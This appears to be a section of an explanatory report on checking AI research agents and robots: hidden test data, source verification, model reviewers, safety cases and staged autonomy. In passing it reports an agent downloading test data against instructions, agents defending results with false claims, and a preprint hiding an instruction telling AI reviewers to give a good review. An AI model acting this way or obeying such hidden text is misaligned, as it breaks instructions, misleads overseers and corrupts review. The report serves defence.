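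Testing on held-back data guards against programs that fit only the examples the model has seen. A laboratory should keep these data where the agent can't reach them, since Queen and colleagues' agent downloaded test data despite instructions not to. The laboratory also has to limit how often it scores the agent on them, because an agent that receives a score after each of a hundred attempts can gradually adapt to data it never sees.

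None of these tests shows that an explanation is right. A false theory can fit the data almost as well as the true one, as Alfred and Sundararaghavan's wrong equation did. Testing an explanation requires changing something that would break the effect if the explanation were correct. If the agent attributes a higher yield to the new solvent being drier, the chemist can add a little water. If the yield doesn't fall, the explanation is wrong, although the higher yield may be real.

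Eulig proposes a simple version of this for simulations: rerunning the agent's measure under conditions just beyond those it tested. Some of his agents had used the share of early light to separate electrons from muons, but at 25 metres that share was 51% for both, so one further run refuted the general claim. Together with recomputing the known correct measure, this test flagged all seven cases in which an agent had defended a right-looking result with a false or overstated claim.

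The combination will work less well on real discoveries, where nobody knows the correct measure in advance. Moving to new conditions can also make a good measure look bad. At 25 metres, only about four photons reached the detector per event, and even the correct measure barely differed between the two particles (42.8% and 41.8%). Eulig attributes this to too little data, so the right response was to simulate more events rather than reject the measure. A rule that automatically discards every claim that weakens under new conditions would have discarded the true one.

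### Check the sources

A report that summarises other people's work needs a different check, to confirm that each source exists and supports the claim it is cited for. These are the first two of the six demands on a truthful report.

Invented references have become more common in published science. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz and colleagues. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a work that didn't exist, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Experts make these errors too. In November, a publisher retracted an editorial by the editors of an education journal. At least nine of its 31 references cited nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors.

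A database lookup can catch fabricated references, but a reference without a match may still be real, since people abbreviate titles and misspell names. Topaz's team used AI to separate such discrepancies from fabrications.

*Retrieval*, in which software searches a database and gives the model the passages it finds, prevents most invented references. The software can copy the reference from the database record, so the model doesn't have to recall it. But the model still writes the sentence that cites the reference. Suppose a paper reports an 82% yield at 60 °C with a catalyst that the chemist doesn't use, and the agent writes that the solvent "gives an 82% yield". The number is in the paper, but the claim is false for her reaction. The search may not even have returned the paragraph that mentions the catalyst.

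A laboratory can make this second check faster by dividing it up:

1. The agent attaches the exact passage on which each claim rests.
2. Software confirms that the passage appears word for word in the source, and that nobody has retracted the source.
3. A reader decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it, including any conditions such as temperature.

Retrieval helps less with the third step because it requires judgment about meaning. A second model can sort out the obvious cases, but the reader should still see any claim the conclusion depends on. The procedure can't detect a relevant paper that the search missed.

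### Ask another model

Model reviewers are quick and cheap, and recent ones catch real errors. The audits of the formal statements found 11 mistakes that human reviewers had missed. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared a model's proofs with human ones and reported 29 errors. Two of the paper's authors checked them and confirmed 26. In the other three, the judge had wrongly faulted the model for proving only the theorem as stated, when the human proof covered cubes as well as squares.

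Those figures measure how often an alarm was right. They leave out the errors the judge missed, which are often the bigger problem. Aletheia's built-in checker, for instance, passed far more wrong answers than right ones. The *Notes* describes a number theory paper that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra checked in 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify then found one, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If each round had independently had a 30% chance of catching it, all 12 would have missed it only 1.4% of the time (0.7¹²), so the rounds probably tended to miss the same thing.

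How a laboratory organises the review can therefore matter as much as the model. OSVerify has one agent propose errors and another test whether each is real. SAGE uses a separate critic to judge explanations of a failed experiment, because a model that scores its own ideas tends to endorse them. The evidence for OSVerify comes from a few cases that its developers chose, so it doesn't give a detection rate.

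Using a different company's model to check a claim helps, but less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

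*Repeated sampling* means asking one model the same question several times and treating disagreement as a warning. It works well for catching errors that vary from run to run. In Eulig's experiment, however, three of the five unguided agents made the same mistake, so a majority vote would have confirmed it.

In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. The idea is that pointing out a flaw is easier than finding the answer from scratch. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories. People who hadn't read the story chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. But one of the two debaters always defended the right answer and could quote the story. In research, both models may make the same error, and the decisive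 evidence may not exist yet.

Hidden text in a paper can also manipulate a model reviewer. Retraction Watch describes a preprint with an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The instruction told any AI system to give the paper a "balanced but ultimately good review". A laboratory can reduce this risk by removing hidden text before the review and asking the model to identify specific errors instead of giving a verdict.

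A model's verdict alone is weak evidence for or against a result. Information Age reports that when a mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's prominent results, the model called it a serious hallucination. That answer gives little reason to doubt the result unless it identifies a faulty step that someone can examine.

### Let the model give no answer

A research tool should be able to report that it couldn't establish something. SAGE does this in a limited way by writing no paper if it has used up its permitted changes of direction and no run has produced a measurement. The missing paper is useful because the reader knows that the agent didn't make up a result. In Ma and colleagues' test on 12 topics, SAGE produced measured results for 11, while a version that relied on a single explanation of each failure did so for five.

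For individual claims, the tool can withhold those in which the model has little confidence. Whether this helps depends on how well confidence separates right from wrong. Suppose a report has 200 claims, of which 30 are wrong, and the tool withholds the 40 with the lowest confidence:

| Quality of the confidence | Wrong claims withheld | Right claims withheld | Share of remaining claims that are wrong |
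|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 18 | 22 | 12 of 160 (7.5%) |
| No better than chance | 6 | 34 | 24 of 160 (15%) |

In the second case, the user loses 34 good claims and the rest are no more reliable than before. Rabanser and colleagues found many agents in or near this situation. Right-or-wrong grading does nothing to discourage it, because it rewards guessing. A laboratory should therefore test a tool's confidence on a few hundred claims from the laboratory's own field that are already known to be true or false. If the confidence is informative, reviewers' time is also best spent on the withheld claims.

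### What checking costs

Take the same report, with 30 wrong claims among 200, and a reviewer who catches 70% of wrong claims and never rejects a right one. At 20 minutes a claim, the first review takes about 67 hours:

wrong claims left = 30 × 0.30 = 9

claims left = 200 − 21 = 179

share wrong = 9 / 179 ≈ 5%

A second reviewer who is equally good and makes independent mistakes leaves 2.7 wrong claims on average, or about 1.6%. The second review takes another 60 hours, which is about nine and a half hours for each error it finds, compared with a little over three for the first review. If the second reviewer catches only 30% of the errors the first one missed, because both find the same errors hard to spot, 3.6% of the claims are still wrong.

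Whether any of this is worthwhile depends on how much time the model saved and how much an undetected error costs. Suppose the model saves the chemist 30 minutes per claim, or 100 hours in all. The table shows how many hours remain after subtracting the reviews and the damage from the errors left over:

| Cost of each undetected error | No review | One review (20 min per claim) | Two independent reviews (20 min) | Two independent reviews (5 min) |
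|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 70 | 24 | −29 | 66 |
| 5 hours | −50 | −12 | −40 | 55 |
| 20 hours | −500 | −147 | −80 | 14 |

If an error wastes an hour, the chemist should check very little. If it wastes five hours and each check takes 20 minutes, she would do better to write the report herself. The calculation somewhat understates the benefit of using the model because it assumes that she would make no mistakes, but it also overstates it by leaving out the time needed to replace rejected claims.

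The last column shows that faster checks can change the decision. Looking up references automatically, attaching the exact passages and supplying code that runs on a clean computer all shorten the reviewer's work, as long as she still catches as many errors. She can also check only the claims on which the conclusion depends. If 40 of the 200 claims matter, two 20-minute reviews of those take about 25 hours, compared with 126 hours for all 200.

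In mathematics, producing a result now often takes far less work than checking it. OpenAI said that an average result in its October release took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If a specialist needed a 40-hour week to check each of the roughly 216 results without a Lean proof, reviewing them all once would take about 8,600 hours, or five years of one person's work. *K2-Horizon* (2026) notes that most mathematics written by models comes without a built-in way to check it. It also reports that new submissions to the main preprint server for mathematics and physics were 53% higher in 2025 than in 2022, and grew by another 30% in the first nine months of 2026. The same specialists have to review those papers too. Developers who supply a Lean proof and a readable explanation do part of the checking that readers would otherwise have to do entirely themselves.

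## Deciding whether to deploy and with how much autonomy

A plant manager who has a requirement, test results and several safeguards still has to decide whether the robot may start work. In safety-critical industries, engineers set out the reasoning for such a decision in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

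### Claim, argument, evidence and defeaters

A safety case makes a claim and gives an argument for it, and each step of the argument needs evidence. Its authors also look for *defeaters*, conditions that would make the argument fail. The table sketches one case for the nut-fitting robot and one for the agent that works on the solvent experiment:

| | Nut-fitting robot | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
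| Claim | The robot can work while people refill the tray, with at most one dangerous failure in a million hours | The agent can draft solvent reports, with at most one wrong yield in 1,000 reaching the group's records |
| Argument | Few failures are harmful, a monitor catches most of those, and a separate stop catches nearly all the rest | The agent makes few errors, software recomputes every yield from the raw data, and a chemist checks the conclusion |
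| Evidence | Logs of failed attempts, staged failures for the monitor, tests of the stop | Past projects with known answers, reruns on a clean computer, reports with planted errors for the chemist |
| Defeaters | Glare blinds the monitor and the stop together; a heavier part lengthens the braking distance | The agent has seen the answers to the past projects; the raw data are wrong, so the rerun repeats the error |

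*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lets a team refute a defeater with evidence, change the system or the argument, or accept the defeater as a remaining doubt. The case is incomplete until the team has done one of these for every defeater. To test for glare, an engineer could shine a lamp into the sensors. If the monitor and the stop both fail, she has to replace at least one of the sensors.

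A team can deal only with the defeaters it has thought of. In September 2008, an electrical fault in the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov (2026) recounts in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that the flow was far above that of the worst credible accident in an earlier risk analysis. The accident led to a new analysis and changes to the protection.

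A safety case also applies only in the context it names. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, built one for SimLingo, a VLA model that drives a car and takes instructions from its user. They argue separately that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as reversing when someone is behind it, and that it accepts safe ones. The case needs both parts because a car that refused every instruction would meet the first requirement but be useless. The case covers only a driving simulator, so it can't support a claim about real streets.

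The person who approves a deployment also has to understand the case for it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that AI-generated documents can look coherent without anyone understanding them. They propose testing whether the decision-maker can explain the argument, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. For example, an assessor might ask a plant manager whether the claim still holds if someone moves a lamp. They worked through an example with an invented robotics company, but have not yet tried the tests on a real decision-maker.

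### When one cause defeats two safeguards

Suppose that the nut-fitting robot has two layers of protection. A runtime monitor stops it when an attempt looks wrong, and a protective stop with its own sensor brakes the arm when it gets too close to a person. The robot fails about 0.95 times an hour, and one failure in 1,000 is potentially harmful. The monitor misses 10% of the harmful cases, and the protective stop fails in 1% of the cases where it has to act. If the layers fail independently, the result is:

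potentially harmful failures per hour = 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095

dangerous failures per hour = 0.00095 × 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷

This is about one dangerous failure in a million hours, just within the limit for performance level d. The estimate is optimistic because it leaves out harmful movements during successful attempts. A monitor as slow as Sentinel would also miss nearly every fast blow.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Sakharov gives a formula that adds the share c of cases in which a single cause defeats both layers. If m is the monitor's miss rate and s is the stop's failure rate in all other cases, then:

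chance that both layers fail = c + (1 − c) × m × s

With c at 5%, this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, and the robot has a dangerous failure about once in 21,000 hours. That is about 50 times as often as before. The table also shows what happens if the factory buys a monitor that misses only 1%:

| Harmful cases that defeat both layers | One dangerous failure in, with a monitor that misses 10% | With a monitor that misses 1% |
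|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 million hours | 10.5 million hours |
| 0.1% | 530,000 hours | 960,000 hours |
| 1% | 96,000 hours | 104,000 hours |
| 5% | 20,700 hours | 21,000 hours |

The better monitor makes the robot ten times safer if the layers fail independently, but barely any safer if 5% of harmful cases defeat both layers, because even a good monitor misses a hazard when glare obscures it.

In this example, the factory measured the stop's 1% failure rate in tests without the shared cause. If the rate covered all harmful cases, the stop couldn't fail in 5% of them. The mistake could happen the same way in practice if the technicians tested the stop only in good light and so never measured how often it fails in glare.

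Sakharov distinguishes three properties that are easy to confuse. Redundancy means a second part can do the job, independence means one part's failure doesn't make the other's more likely, and diversity means the parts work on different principles. A camera and a laser scanner are diverse, but they are not independent if both trigger the same brake or share a power supply.

Testing can support the other numbers in the calculation. By the rule of three divided by the number of trials, it would take 30 staged failures that the monitor catches, 300 successful stops, and 3,000 failed attempts without a harmful one, which is about 3,200 hours of operation. Showing that shared causes defeat both layers in at most 0.1% of cases would take 3,000 staged hazards, which would have to include causes nobody has thought of. An engineer therefore has to support this number mainly by examining the design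 and tracing every sensor, cable, program and maintenance routine the two layers share.

Language models that review a research agent's work also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges who are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases, while at 7.7 times that rate they would both be wrong in about 5%.

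When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six frontier models, the panel's equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the accuracy of its majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier models from different companies did better on their own, at 93.3%. A laboratory would probably gain more from another kind of check, such as recomputing the yields from the raw data, than from adding weaker judges.

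### Five stages

An untested robot shouldn't start among people, so developers usually extend its autonomy in stages. The criteria below are examples for a nut-fitting station that needs a success rate of 99.95%:

| Stage | Enter when | Stop or go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The requirement and operating conditions are in writing | The policy misses its target under any expected disturbance or combination of disturbances |
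| Alongside people, without control | The policy has met its target in simulation | It would have made a harmful movement, or it disagrees with the workers more often than the plan allows |
| Supervised use | The protective stop has worked in 300 tests out of 300 | The arm touches a person, the stop fails, or the supervisor steps in more often than planned |
| Limited autonomy (one station, one task) | The robot has completed 6,000 cycles without a failure | It stops the line four times in five shifts, or a harmful movement gets past both layers |
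| Wider use | Each new station has passed its own tests, and technicians have practised restoring the old version | An incident at one station has a cause that others share |

A robot that barely meets the requirement stops the line once in five shifts on average. It would stop the line four or more times in only about 2% of five-shift periods, so this criterion will seldom remove a robot that meets the requirement.

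In the second stage, often called *shadow mode*, the existing controller or a worker does the job while the new policy only records what it would have done (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). This safely reveals wrong decisions under real lighting and with real parts but, like a test on recordings, can't reveal drift.

The other stages have gaps too. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) notes that a repeatable simulation can't show how quickly a hardware relay responds, and that a field trial can't reveal a software timing fault that nobody logged. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends using the same small set of core measures at every stage, so that developers can see how much performance drops from one stage to the next. They couldn't see this if the simulation reported success rates and the field trial reported only hours worked.

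A research agent can go through the same stages:

1. It repeats past projects whose answers the laboratory knows. It moves on if it meets the accuracy target, and goes back if it invents data.
2. It works on a current project in parallel with the chemist, who sees its report only after finishing her own. If the agent reaches a wrong conclusion that she would not have noticed, the trial stops.
3. It drafts reports that she checks in full. The laboratory suspends it if a material claim has no support.
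4. It completes routine analyses without review, but can't order chemicals or use up samples. If a random check finds more errors than the limit allows, full review resumes.
5. Other groups use it once it has passed tests on their own data. They stop if their projects turn out to differ from the tested ones.

*The Last Human Gate* (2026) notes that an agent in shadow operation adds to the existing work, so this stage can't show that the agent can replace any of it. The paper also recommends writing the stop criteria into the operating agreement in advance. Otherwise, a manager who is behind schedule has to decide whether a third incident is serious enough to stop the agent. Under *ARC* (2026), a proposed governance scheme for robots, a robot earns its level of autonomy through logged, supervised work and drops one level automatically, without a manager's decision, if it no longer meets the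 conditions. No robot can reach the highest level, which allows work without any supervision or limits, because *ARC* considers the available evidence insufficient to support it.

### How well people supervise

A human supervisor is a weaker safeguard than she appears, and she tends to miss a larger share of the robot's errors as it improves and its errors become rarer. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

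If supervisors behave the same way, some of the benefit of a better robot is lost:

failures in half of attempts: 0.50 × 0.07 = 3.5% of attempts fail unnoticed

failures in one attempt in 100: 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3% fail unnoticed

The robot fails 50 times less often, but unnoticed failures become only about 12 times rarer because the supervisor misses a larger share of failures. The exact figures won't carry over from searching images to watching a robot arm. But if the supervisor will see one failure a week in use, a safety case shouldn't rely on a detection rate from a trial in which she saw one every ten minutes.

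In March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's human operator was supposed to watch the road but was looking at her phone. US accident investigators named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate oversight of its operators as a contributing factor.

Reading reports has similar limits. Queen and colleagues' reviewers knew to look for errors but missed nearly all the planted ones when they had only the report and code.

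A laboratory or factory can plant occasional test failures, so that supervisors regularly have something to find and managers learn how many failures supervisors miss. It can also ask supervisors for decisions instead of constant attention. In Queen and colleagues' system, for example, the scientist steps in only between rounds of work. This works for analysis, which the scientist can undo, but not for a fast-moving arm, whose safety case should not rely on a person reacting within a second.

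### What a change does to old evidence

Test results describe the system that took the test. After a change, the engineer has to go through the safety case and find every piece of evidence that depended on the old part:

| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | Evidence that can still apply | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | Success rate, share of failures that are harmful, the monitor's miss rate and alarm threshold | Tests of the protective stop | Whole tasks, the monitor, and harmful commands for the planner |
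| New camera | Everything that depends on its images, which may include the stop | Braking tests | The policy and monitor in all approved lighting, and a new search for shared causes |
| New task | The list of hazards and most of what rests on it | Failure rates of relays and brakes | The whole case, starting with the hazards |

If the factory replaces both the monitor's old camera and the stop's laser scanner with the same new camera, a dirty lens can make both safeguards fail. No test of the camera alone would reveal this problem, and each safeguard may still pass its own test.

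Updates are harder to notice in research agents, because a company can change a hosted model without changing its name. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government by Rabanser and several of the same researchers, recommends retesting regularly because newer models are not always more reliable. A laboratory should use a fixed model version where it can, and test the old and new versions on the same past projects before switching.

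Small comparisons can mislead. Suppose that on 100 projects the new version fails at eight that the old one solved and solves three that the old one didn't, so its success rate drops by five percentage points. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 23% of the time. The laboratory needs to test more projects to tell whether the update made the agent worse.

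Changing one thing at a time makes failures easier to trace. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) describes teaching a humanoid robot to dance. Each version made one intended change and was tested first in simulation. The first run on the real robot was under a crane that could catch it, and the robot danced on the open floor only after a clean run. The exact effect of each change still couldn't be measured, because the floor, operator and session also varied.

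The factory should also keep the old version installed. If nothing else has changed, the evidence that supported that version will apply again after a rollback. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) combines compatibility checks, shadow mode and this kind of rollback for robots, but reports tests only in simulation and on single robots. It acknowledges that worn motors, sensor noise and people nearby could cause problems that didn't appear in simulation.

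A robot that keeps learning in use changes without anyone deciding to update it. *ARC* therefore permits autonomy up to level 4 for a fixed model, but only up to level 3 for one that learns on site. Robots that learn from a whole fleet are limited to level 2 unless each site approves the changes.

### Logs, incidents and responsibility

To investigate a robot's failure, an engineer needs a timestamped log of the model version, sensor data, commands, monitor scores and every human intervention. A research agent's log should contain its searches, code, raw results and abandoned analyses.

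Queen and colleagues tested how much such records help in finding errors. They took 50 claims from their agent's work on variable stars, falsified 25 and had another model look for the false ones. The checking model scored 0.97 with the complete record and 0.27 with only the report, on a measure that combines the share of false claims it found with the share of its flagged claims that were false. The test covers only claims that contradict the record, so it doesn't show how well the model would find errors in the record itself.

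Incidents without injuries are worth reporting too. When the monitor misses a harmful movement but the protective stop prevents an injury, the factory learns something about both layers. The Princeton researchers recommend a reporting system like that of US aviation, where pilots and others can describe safety problems confidentially. They also recommend that each report state whether the agent was inconsistent, failed to recognise its own uncertainty or had some other weakness, so that organisations can learn from each other's failures.

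Organisations generally can't shift responsibility to the model. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its chatbot had given a customer. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind courts elsewhere, so the Princeton researchers go too far when they cite the case as establishing that organisations are responsible for their agents' outputs. Still, a company would be unwise to rely on a different outcome. In research, the people who sign a paper are responsible for its contents.

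Responsibility can fall on the person with the least control. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. A deployment plan should therefore name who can stop the system, who approves changes and who reviews incidents, and give them the time and authority to do these jobs. Customers also depend on the model's developer for evidence they can't produce themselves. Barrett and colleagues note that developers of frontier models don't currently supply safety cases that a robotics company could build into its own.

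### How much autonomy to allow

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that unpredictably fails one task in ten can be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but would be unacceptable if its output took effect without review. In their March 2026 submission, they judged that no agent came close to the 99.9% to 99.999% reliability they expect unattended work in critical areas to require.

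How reliable an agent must be depends on the harm it could do as well as on its autonomy. An agent that compiles a private reading list overnight works unattended but can do little harm. The FDA's draft guidance accounts for this by rating both the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision.

Bisht and colleagues want to keep people involved in natural science, though not necessarily in mathematics. They regard current agents as co-scientists and leave at least one of four tasks to people: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, running the experiment or interpreting the results. They are particularly concerned about the choice of problem, and cite a study of 41.3 million papers which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrinks by 4.6%.

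A chemist who only poses the question would satisfy this position, so it is less strict than it sounds. It also offers little protection if she can't judge the answer. On a task with a clear score, Queen and colleagues' agent did nearly as well without an expert as with one. A person therefore seems most valuable where there is no clear score, such as when deciding whether a result matters or what else could explain it.

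Robot developers can argue for deploying earlier because reliability depends on data that only deployment can supply. Rare situations occur mainly in use, and methods such as DAgger and Recap learn from the mistakes a robot makes when it acts on its own. Humanoid deployments are still cautious, though. TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* describes those of Agility Robotics, Figure and UBTech as closer to targeted pilots than to broad rollouts.

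The earlier calculation shows both the value and the danger of a large fleet. If 100 nut-fitting robots work around the clock for a year, they produce about 830 potentially harmful failures, far more than a test station would. About one of these gets past both layers if the layers fail independently, but about 42 do if 5% of cases defeat both. In the second case, the company would learn of the shared cause from its accident reports.

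A company can collect much of the same data behind a fence, where a dangerous movement hits nothing or a dummy. This works for factory robots, which can do their normal jobs behind a fence, but less well for home robots, because a fenced robot never meets a child who grabs its arm. To learn about such situations, developers would need attended trials with robots too light and weak to injure anyone, and those robots may be too weak for some household jobs, such as lifting a full laundry basket.
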